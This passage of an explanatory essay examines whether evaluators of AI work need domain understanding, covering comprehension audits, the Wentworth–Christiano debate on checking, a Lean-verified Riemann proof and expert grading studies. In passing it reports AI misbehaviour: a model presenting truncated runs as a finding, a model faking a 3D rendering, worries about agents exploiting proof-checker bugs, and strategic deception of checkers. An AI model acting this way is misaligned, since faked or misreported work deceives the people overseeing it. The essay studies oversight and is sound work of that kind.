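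Evaluators of AI systems often lack feedback on whether their judgments were right. A software maintainer who accepts a bad change may hear about it when something breaks, but someone who rates a chatbot's medical advice will rarely find out what happened to the patient. If the only feedback is whether other raters agreed, the rater learns to predict other raters. If they are all too fond of long answers, each will see the others' ratings as confirmation. Kahneman and Klein describe a more extreme case, an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

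The conditions can hold for one part of a job but not another. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Likewise, a pharmacist who is excellent at judging drug interactions may be poor at judging whether a worried patient will understand the warning. "Experienced pharmacist" is therefore too broad a qualification for a rubric that covers both.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so an evaluator who doesn't meet them may still be able to contribute through explicit reasoning. A pharmacologist who has never seen a patient take two new drugs together can still work out that they shouldn't be combined. Other people then need to see the reasoning, because they can't rely on the pharmacologist's track record to judge the conclusion.

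### Whether people can tell what they don't understand

Evaluators can't reliably judge how well they understand a domain. Kahneman and Klein found confidence to be an unreliable guide, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter stays up, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't.

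Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that people with little skill make mistakes, and that the same lack of skill prevents them from recognising those mistakes. In their experiments, participants who scored in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile, but placed themselves at about the 62nd.

The Wikipedia article *Dunning–Kruger effect* notes that mathematical analyses have since challenged the effect or its explanation. Suppose, for example, that nobody has any idea how good they are, and everyone guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is about the 12th or 13th percentile, will overestimate themselves by nearly 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 87th or 88th, will underestimate themselves by nearly 30. The result looks much like Kruger and Dunning's, although the weakest people have no less insight into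 their own ability than anyone else.

Luck adds to the pattern. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so an accurate estimate of their usual performance looks like overconfidence. Comparing people's estimates with a single test score therefore can't show that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own ability.

If everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile, their guesses don't show who is skilled, so they are useless for choosing evaluators whichever explanation is right. The more relevant result, from one of the 1999 studies, is that students who were weak at grammar also graded other people's grammar less accurately than stronger students did. The arithmetic about self-estimates doesn't explain this result. It is hardly surprising, since a grader who doesn't know a rule can't tell when a sentence breaks it.

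### A working test

These accounts suggest a working test of whether someone understands a domain well enough to judge criteria in it. The evaluator should be able to explain what each criterion is for, construct bad work that passes the criteria and good work that fails them, and say where their own knowledge ends. This test is a synthesis of the accounts and has not been evaluated in a trial.

An evaluator's explanation of what a criterion is for shows whether they can connect it to the purpose of the work. The knee checklist limits the number of days of use because longer use can do harm and persistent pain may need a diagnosis. An evaluator who knows this can also tell when the limit should change.

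Constructing work that gets the wrong verdict is harder, because the evaluator has to change one part of the work and anticipate what the criteria will miss. The knee checklist wrongly passes a reply that recommends ibuprofen to a man on warfarin, and wrongly fails one that asks about his medicines and waits for his answer. The premortem, an exercise Kahneman and Klein recommend, could help. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down the reasons. An evaluator could imagine that a reply with full marks has put the man in hospital, and list ways that could have happened.

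Asking evaluators a general question about the limits of their knowledge won't work, because they can't reliably rate their own understanding. It is better to ask which facts about a particular patient would make them pass the case to someone else. A pharmacist might mention severe kidney disease. An evaluator who can't think of anything probably doesn't know what could go wrong, though it's possible that they know everything relevant.

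Grading a task with clear right answers may require little understanding of the topic. Suppose a teacher asks for the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20, and the answer key gives 5. Anyone with the key can mark the answers correctly. But a pupil who thinks the method is to subtract the smaller number from the larger also gets 5, and a teacher who relies on the key will pass that pupil. If the key has a misprint, the same teacher will mark every correct answer wrong. A teacher who understands the topic can anticipate the subtraction mistake and ask about 12 and 20 instead, where subtraction gives 8 and the right answer is 4.

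An experienced editor could probably easily write a smooth paragraph that meets a style guide but misleads the reader. The editor might find it harder to say what each criterion is for, because much of an editor's skill may be like that of the nurses, who could not at first explain theirs. The test would then underrate the editor, but questions about particular manuscripts could bring out the reasons, as questions about particular infants did. The limits of the editor's knowledge need more attention, because someone who can judge the prose of a medical article may have no basis for judging its claims, and good prose may make false claims more persuasive.

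A music critic who can't play the piano can still describe a performance that has every note right but no sense of where a phrase is going, and the test doesn't require the critic to give that performance. In other fields, such as software, describing a flawed result is harder to separate from producing one, because the most convincing way to show that a set of software tests is inadequate is to write a faulty program that passes them. The test therefore requires some skill at the work in certain domains, but it doesn't establish how much skill judges need in general.

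### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define the minimum understanding people need to oversee work done by AI, which they call the cognitive integrity threshold. The overseer must be able to find contradictions and unsupported steps that fluent language hides, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when the evidence is too thin or the risk too high to continue. An overseer needs all three abilities, because strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

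Understanding a domain well enough takes less than full skill at the task. Software developers need to reason about how a program could fail and which properties must always hold, but they don't need to remember the programming language's syntax. Doctors need to be able to list the plausible diagnoses, spot contradictions and know when to call for help, even if they couldn't make the diagnosis without AI.

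It is unclear how much of the reasoning the overseer must be able to reconstruct. Lin and colleagues write that the threshold does not require full reconstruction, but also that oversight depends on a human being able to replicate the reasoning when the AI system is wrong or unavailable. The second requirement is much stricter, and for a long proof or a large program, meeting it comes close to doing the work oneself.

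Their threshold also has more to do with judging outputs than with judging criteria. A doctor could find every contradiction in an AI system's report and still accept a checklist that leaves out something important. The working test addresses this by requiring an example of bad work that would pass the checklist.

### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a way to examine understanding directly. They worry that staff at AI companies approve AI-generated code and experiments without understanding them. Across more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories, they found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code roughly halved between early 2024 and mid-2026. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though it doesn't measure what they understand.

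In an audit, independent experts choose a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it in detail before telling the staff responsible, then call those staff to a meeting at short notice so they have little time to cram. The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask follow-up questions and try to establish what the staff understood when they approved the work, rather than what they have learned since.

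The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required depth | What it applies to | What staff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, the process followed | Thorough answers from at least one person on each important aspect |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models, root causes of their behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

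In one of the paper's fictional cases, a program scores versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to use. The team lead explains its design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the program fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore beat completed runs on measures for which it had no real score. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

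The program's scoring rule is a set of criteria, one of which is faulty. The team could give the reasons for the overall design but couldn't predict how it would score an unusual case. General questions would not have revealed this, which is a reason to ask evaluators to construct cases that get the wrong verdict.

An audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing gaps in less critical areas. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the company would suspend the responsible unit's authority to release anything, withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. The company is not supposed to punish individuals for a failure, since fear of punishment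 would encourage them to hide gaps.

Another fictional case shows that passing an audit doesn't establish good judgement. An engineer gets an odd test result, reruns the test, gets a normal result and reports only that one. When asked to justify excluding the first run, the engineer admits to being unable to. The team still passes, because Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of scientific judgement by someone who understands the work. That is reasonable for an audit of comprehension, but a company choosing evaluators should worry about the engineer, because dropping an unwelcome result without a reason is one way that flawed work gets approved.

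No company has yet tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot without binding consequences, in which two auditors would work full-time for three months. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the auditors' training and access. They suggest at least 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten pieces of work would fail. If one in twenty would fail, the auditors would need 45 audits for the same chance.

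If the pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the audits might be bad at detecting gaps. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which from the pilot. The company could check the audits by including some teams that almost certainly lack understanding, such as engineers who received an unfamiliar program the day before. If the auditors passed those teams too, the company would know not to rely on the other passes.

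### What an approval is worth

The value of evaluators' verdicts varies by degree, although a pass mark sorts evaluators into only two groups. Suppose 20% of an AI system's outputs hide a flaw, and an evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 800 are good and the evaluator approves 760 of them. The number of flawed outputs the evaluator also approves depends on how many of the 200 flaws they catch.

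| Share of flaws caught | Flawed outputs approved | All outputs approved | Risk that an approved output is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 20% |
| 10% | 180 | 940 | 19% |
| 50% | 100 | 860 | 12% |
| 80% | 40 | 800 | 5% |
| 95% | 10 | 770 | 1% |

If 20% of outputs are flawed and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, approval by a judge who catches 10% of the flawed outputs is almost useless, because it lowers the chance that an output is flawed only from 20% to 19%. Approval by a judge who catches 80% lowers it to 5%. A judge who catches only 5% provides no information, because good and flawed outputs are equally likely to be rejected.

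Understanding a domain helps a judge catch more flaws without rejecting more good work, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show understanding. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a judge who rejects 80% of them all at random will catch about 80% of the flawed outputs, but will also reject about 80% of the good ones. That leaves about 40 flawed outputs and 160 good ones approved, so 20% of the approved outputs are flawed, the same share as before the review.

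The risk also depends on how often the AI system makes mistakes. If only 2% of outputs were flawed, the judge who catches 10% of flaws would leave a risk of 1.9%. If half were flawed, the judge who catches 80% would leave a risk of 17%. A company could therefore have a good record with a poor evaluator if its system were rarely wrong. That record would be little evidence of how well the evaluator would judge a worse system.

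This arithmetic doesn't produce the sudden collapse that Lin and colleagues expect below their threshold. They argue that AI assistance hides a person's loss of understanding until something unusual happens. That could well make a gradual loss look sudden, since a reviewer might keep catching routine flaws while losing the ability to catch rare ones. But their paper doesn't measure where the threshold lies, which should depend partly on the stakes. A 5% risk may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations but far too high for drug doses.

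An organisation can estimate a judge's catch rate by planting known errors, and Lin and colleagues suggest such checks for doctors and programmers. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a judge finds 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%, which in the example corresponds to a risk of between roughly 10% and 1.5%. Somebody also has to think of each planted error, so the estimate leaves out flaws that nobody in the organisation would recognise.

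Training on a judge's verdicts can concentrate a system's mistakes among the flaws the judge misses. A judge who catches 80% of flaws might catch every flaw of four common kinds and none of a fifth. Training on that judge's verdicts would discourage the first four kinds but not the fifth. If the system kept producing flaws as often, but only of the fifth kind, the judge would catch none of them. The risk of a flaw in an approved output would rise from 5% to about 21%, slightly worse than with no judge, because the judge would still reject some good work.

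## Whether a judge must be able to do the work judged

Most people who hire a surgeon or pay for an app couldn't do the work themselves, yet they have to decide whether it is good. Researchers disagree about how well such people can judge an AI system's work. Some expect a judge who doesn't know the field to approve bad work without realising it. Others think checking work is so much easier than doing it that the judge can manage with far less knowledge.

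### The ignorant client

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the pessimistic case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The post opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that drawing them is possible in principle.

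Wentworth expects people who delegate thinking they couldn't do themselves to end up like this client by default. The argument has four premises:

1. The client asks for the wrong thing, because they don't know what they need or what is possible.
2. The client misreads the answer.
3. The client can't tell a good expert from a bad one.
4. The client doesn't find out that any of this has happened, so they can't learn from it.

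Wentworth concludes that the client's ignorance is probably the main obstacle to delegating such work, and that making the AI system a better expert does little to remove it.

In one of the post's examples, a language model proposes an action, and someone asks it whether people will be happy with the outcome. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. But a prediction of typical text is no evidence about whether anyone will be happy. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment research would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

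### Bad requests and misread answers

A good expert can often make up for a bad request. The man with the sore knee asked only what he could take, but a pharmacist would have asked about his other medicines before answering. Critics of the post noted that the client in the sketch could have looked at some drawings and asked for changes. That works when clients recognise what they want when they see it. An app's owner can see that a button is in the wrong place, but not that the app stores passwords unsafely.

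Misreading is harder to fix by improving the expert's explanations. Developers could train an AI system to explain its answers in the way its audience understands best, but they could check the accuracy of those explanations only in subjects they understood. They would have to hope that the system explained itself equally well in other subjects.

Wentworth suggests better interfaces as a partial remedy, and gives the example of an aeroplane with identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident. A small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem without the pilots having to learn anything. But the designer had to know which mistake pilots were making. Likewise, the designer of an interface that prevented the boss's mistake about the language model would already have to understand why it was a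 mistake.

### Telling good experts from bad

The most common objection to Wentworth is that people successfully delegate expert work all the time. Tim Cook ran Apple without being able to design an iPhone, and no single person could design a whole one.

Wentworth replied that successful delegation mostly involves standardised products, whose quality other experts can judge even if the customer can't. Placebos easily fool patients, but doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. Custom work for a customer who doesn't know the field tends to go worse. Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, paid someone to build a simple app to keep track of customers, and it was a mess. At the companies Wentworth knew that made good software, most managers were or had been software engineers.

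The uncle didn't need to know programming to notice that the app was slow and full of bugs. He had trouble choosing a competent developer beforehand, because he couldn't afford to pay several to build the whole app and compare the results. A company choosing an AI system can make that comparison, because it costs little to give ten systems the same task and keep the best result. But this helps only with flaws the company can see. If it can't see them, it will pick the result that looks best, which may be the one whose flaws are best hidden.

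Wentworth also concedes quite a lot in his reply. Someone can buy a kettle without understanding electrical insulation because engineers wrote a safety standard and somebody enforces it. Someone has to have the understanding, but it needn't be the buyer. Evaluation with rubrics is similar, in that an expert writes the rubric and cheap graders apply it. New kinds of AI work may have no such standard yet, or only one written to catch human mistakes.

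The claim about managers is harder to assess. Wentworth guessed that Steve Jobs could have done basically any part of designing an iPhone, and that Boeing, which has no comparable leader, makes planes that are far from optimal. Nobody knows how good an optimal plane would be, so it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the guess about Boeing.

### Failures that nobody notices

Clients who can see that something has gone wrong can try again, so much of the argument depends on how often failures stay hidden. Wentworth accepts that clients sometimes notice them. Critics listed many achievements that were hard to produce but easy to judge. Engineers needed years to put astronauts on the Moon, but President Kennedy could have offered a prize for it without knowing any rocket science, because anyone could see whether it had happened.

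Wentworth argued in a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), that if you thoroughly research an object in your house, you will usually find a flaw that you hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. A badly placed screen, for example, can give its owner a sore neck hours later, and the owner may not connect the two. One reader objected that a person can tell that a water bottle is watertight without being able to make one. Both are right, because some properties of a bottle are easy to check and others, such as whether the plastic is harmful over many years, are not.

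Wentworth thinks a single property that is both necessary for AI safety and hard to verify is enough to cause trouble. One candidate is that the system isn't strategically deceiving the people who check it. In a rubric, this would be a gating criterion, because passing every other check can't make up for failing it. Another commenter replied that "strategic deception" covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect, and that each detection is evidence about what else the training process may have produced.

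People can also improve their checks without mastering the field. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox, couldn't have obtained a vaccine by offering a prize, partly because nobody in his time had a standard way to tell whether a remedy worked. In a modern trial, researchers give the vaccine to volunteers chosen at random, give the others a placebo, and count how many in each group fall ill. A statistician who knows little immunology can analyse the result. But someone still has to decide what to count and for how long. A trial that stopped after a month wouldn't show that a vaccine's protection fades after a year.

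A client might try to delegate that decision too, by hiring one person to design the check and another to approve the design. Wentworth thought the client in the sketch would do better to stop making such plans and draw some lines on a piece of paper. This seems right as long as the client knows nothing, because each new adviser poses the same problem as the last. It applies less to a client who knows which outcomes matter and needs help only with measuring them.

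Wentworth's conclusion is more moderate than the sketch suggests. The best remedy is a client who is also an expert, but a client who understands somewhat more will usually do somewhat better, even without understanding everything. On that view, a person's judgement can be useful even if they couldn't do the whole job themselves.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose a ward manager has 30 nurses, each with a different number of hours left to work this month, and needs a team whose hours add up to exactly 300. There are 2³⁰ possible teams, or about 1.07 billion, and trying one a second would take 34 years. But if someone proposes a team, the manager can add up its hours in under a minute. Each extra nurse doubles the number of possible teams but adds at most one number to the sum. Some search methods are much faster than trying every team, but checking a proposed team is still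 far easier, and the check works equally well whether the proposal came from a colleague, a computer program or a lucky guess.

The manager doesn't need to know how to find the team, but does need to know that hours are the right thing to add up. A team could have exactly 300 hours between them and include nobody trained to give intravenous drugs. A computer could easily check for that training too, once somebody had thought to include it. The argument that checking is easy is therefore about applying criteria, and it assumes the criteria are already right.

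NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Wentworth argues that most real problems aren't like this, and gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves one's long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a program that would check this. A commenter made the point more exact by noting that NP contains only problems already stated in mathematical terms, and nobody has stated the fridge problem that way. More computing power wouldn't help, because the problem lacks a definition of success.

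Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, has made the best-known case that checking is easier. Christiano thinks this holds in almost every field of research and development, and gave examples:

- A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it.
- An engineer can test a computer chip by running programs on it, which is much easier than building one.
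- Judging software is easier than writing it, if the judge can use it, ask for clear explanations and see good tests.
- Evaluating ideas in less settled fields, such as philosophy and alignment, also seems easier than producing them, though Christiano acknowledged that the evidence there is less objective. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined how far this is true of alignment research.

These examples are good evidence that a judge can be less skilled than the person who did the work, but weaker evidence that a judge can do without domain understanding. The mediocre computer scientist still knows computer science, and someone has to choose the programs that test the chip.

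Wentworth answered that in many fields most of the difficulty is in knowing what questions to ask. Someone who can't program can see that a piece of code works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand it or change it later. In cryptography, people had to discover the many ways an attacker might break a cipher before they could recognise a good one, so a quick check can depend on decades of work by people who understood the field. One participant in the debate guessed that designing AES, a very widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what a good cipher must withstand.

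Experts can also miss flaws when they know exactly what they are checking. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

A reply to Wentworth's later post distinguished the claim that checking is easier than producing from the claim that checking is easy. Suppose a proof takes a year to find and a month to check. Checking is twelve times easier, but a judge who has only an afternoon can do little more than guess. The first claim matters to someone deciding whether to delegate work or do it themselves, since a fridge with hidden faults may still be much better than one they could build. Someone deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to release needs a reliable check, however much harder the system was to build. Other commenters doubted that Christiano had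 ever thought checking was easy in general. One pointed to hiring, where Christiano thinks it is hard to verify that a person is good at the job.

Judges can make checking easier by rejecting whatever they can't follow. For example, no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer can accept only programs whose loops clearly end. Some good work will be rejected too, which matters less if an AI system can easily try again. Judges can still miss flaws in work they wrongly believe they have followed.

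### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. It is the largest recent test of checking a proof without following its argument. Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper explaining the argument, only source code. Almost nobody could have read the code, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

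*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that the rules allow each step, without having to assess whether the step is illuminating or plausible.

The mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they had established:

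1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers did almost all the work for the last three. By the evening of the release, Sutherland (2026) had recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check rules out a proof that assumes what it is supposed to prove. To compare the statements, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. So nothing in the 17 million lines could have changed what the terms meant.

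The people who ran these programs also had to trust them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI systems became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent do this without being asked. As a precaution, Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was among several checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. The verifiers thus judged the proof without following it, but they knew a lot about how proof checking can fail.

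A computer can't establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of those other points lie on one particular line in the plane of complex numbers. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the release's statements clause by clause, shows that without the clause excluding −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false, because −2 isn't on the line.

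Another clause excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its version has a meaningless placeholder there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe their work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), wrote the definition that produces this placeholder. The formal statement of the hypothesis that Loeffler first announced didn't exclude 1, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the placeholder had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The placeholder is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless. Lean would have given no warning in either case, because false statements also compile.

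Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such proofs, has a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A version that looks right in Lean is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake when they tried and failed to prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author remembered to exclude 0 but typed *a* twice, so the statement became *a*ⁿ + *a*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This is true, and a good student could prove it in a few lines. Every checker would accept the proof, and a careless reader might announce that it proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

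The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it, but other statements are much longer. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means. According to Xena, nobody was known to have claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which could make the theorem easier to prove.

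People can also attach a valid proof to the wrong claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily have thought it proved the conjecture.

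The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the idea that a judge must be able to do the work. Nobody who certified it had been able to prove the hypothesis, and they didn't need to follow Claude's reasoning or trust its motives. Each of Wentworth's four problems had a solution: the request was precise, a program compared the answer with the request, the expert's reputation was irrelevant, and a failure would have shown up as an error. But all of this depended on people who understood the hypothesis well enough to notice that the number 1 might cause a problem.

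The case is also unusually favourable. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, mathematicians agree on what it means, and its formal statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Certifying the knee advice in the same way would require a formal definition of advice that suits a patient. Wentworth makes this point about the fridge, saying that even with a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best by Wentworth's own values, Wentworth couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

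Certification also doesn't explain why the theorem is true, which mathematicians want to learn from a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. If an evaluator's criteria had included teaching mathematicians something, a proof that compiled would not have been enough.

### Choosing between experts

When there is no such check, a judge who can't assess the work may try to assess whoever did it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a novice who can't evaluate the question directly has to decide which to believe. Goldman identified five sources of evidence:

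- the arguments the experts give for their views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including any credentials
- signs of interests or biases
- their track records.

Goldman was writing about human experts. The evidence is weaker when the expert is an AI system trained on people's approval.

Of the evidence a novice might use to judge an AI system, arguments lose the most value when the system is trained on approval. Goldman thought that a novice who couldn't follow the substance might still notice which expert had an answer to every objection, but conceded that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression, and training on approval is a form of coaching. Suppose that 1,000 possible arguments would convince a particular novice and that 100 of them are sound. If training rewards only approval, it doesn't favour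 the sound ones, and an argument picked at random would have a one in ten chance of being sound. The odds may be better if the system learned good reasoning elsewhere in its training, and a longer or more expert examination would eliminate many of the bad arguments, but the novice can't tell how much either has helped. An argument keeps its full value as evidence only if it ends in something the novice can check, as a Lean proof does.

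Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they could have disagreed. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Suppose a question has two answers that seem equally likely at first, and each expert is right 80% of the time. An answer that three experts reach independently is 98.5% likely to be right, but an answer from three copies of one model that always agree is only 80% likely to be right. Agreement among models from different companies falls somewhere in between, because they learned from much of the same text and from similar human ratings. Their agreement may be weakest as evidence on hard questions, since AI judges often fail on problems they can't solve themselves.

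Credentials for an AI system consist largely of test scores, and a score can be no better than the criteria behind it. A medical degree is also evidence of more than exam performance, because people who pass medical exams have usually spent years treating patients under supervision. An AI system could pass the same exams without the abilities that normally go with them. The novice still has to decide whether to trust whoever designed the test, which is the original problem with a different expert. This may be easier if the test designers have known training and no stake in the result.

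A novice can still use evidence of bias, but mainly as a reason for caution. The novice may have to investigate to learn that a drug company pays a particular doctor, but already knows that a system trained on approval tends to please its raters. Knowing this doesn't help the novice choose between two systems trained in the same way, but it does help in deciding which answers to distrust, since an answer that the user would dislike hearing is less likely to result from that tendency.

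Track records are the best evidence a novice has for judging an expert. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the date of an eclipse, but can go outside and see whether it happens. After many correct predictions, the novice has good grounds for trusting the next one. Track records work for AI systems too, provided that the outcomes don't depend on whether anyone liked the answers, and they work particularly well when people can test a system thousands of times in an afternoon.

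A track record includes only cases where someone could eventually see the result, and people most need to rely on experts in the other cases. An astronomer's success in predicting eclipses is some evidence that they are right about the temperature inside a star, because both involve the same physics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude would be excellent evidence of its mathematical ability, but weaker evidence about whether it would give good advice on a sore knee. To decide how much weaker, a novice would need to know what the two tasks have in common, which takes some understanding of both. Developers also replace their systems every few months, so the record may belong to an earlier model than the one giving the advice.

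## What human experts notice and miss

A novice who relies on experts assumes that they notice what the novice can't. Several recent studies provide evidence about this assumption. In them, experts judged AI systems' work in their own fields or checked the tests that companies use to grade such work.

### Staff who graded AI on their own jobs

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether AI models could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six leading models were given roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

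*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch judged the work by the standards it applies to its employees, and would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met mostly the easier items.

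One of the mistakes would have been easy for an outsider to miss. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could process and produce (their token budget), and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose 100 such runs produce 60 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 22 blanks. Counting the blanks as failures gives a success rate of 60%, and leaving them out gives 77%. Neither figure is reliable, because the runs that needed the most text were probably the harder ones. The experimenter has to raise the limit and rerun them. People who run these experiments for a living know that a blank often means a fault in the set-up. A grader without that experience who checked only for a clear finding backed by numbers would probably have passed the report.

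The staff also judged matters of taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart had too much information to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch would have got a more flattering result if the models had done the grading.

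Grades from Epoch's staff separated models that benchmarks did not. On Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But on Epoch's own tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

These results come from a few tasks at one organisation, whose staff have a personal interest in whether AI can replace them. The staff may also mark down a good chart because it doesn't look like one of theirs. But they don't seem determined to find fault. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

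The Remote Labor Index applies a similar method to freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. The Decoder describes one project in which GPT-5.5 faked a 3D rendering, which an evaluator could catch only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. Someone who builds such models would know to open the file, because a client needs more than a picture to use the design.

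### Faults that experts found in widely used tests

Experts have also found mistakes in the criteria. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem describes something to fix, and a model succeeds if its code changes pass tests that it can't see, which come from a human programmer's original fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after a review intended to remove bad problems from an earlier version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers took part in the review, and each problem was checked by three of them independently.

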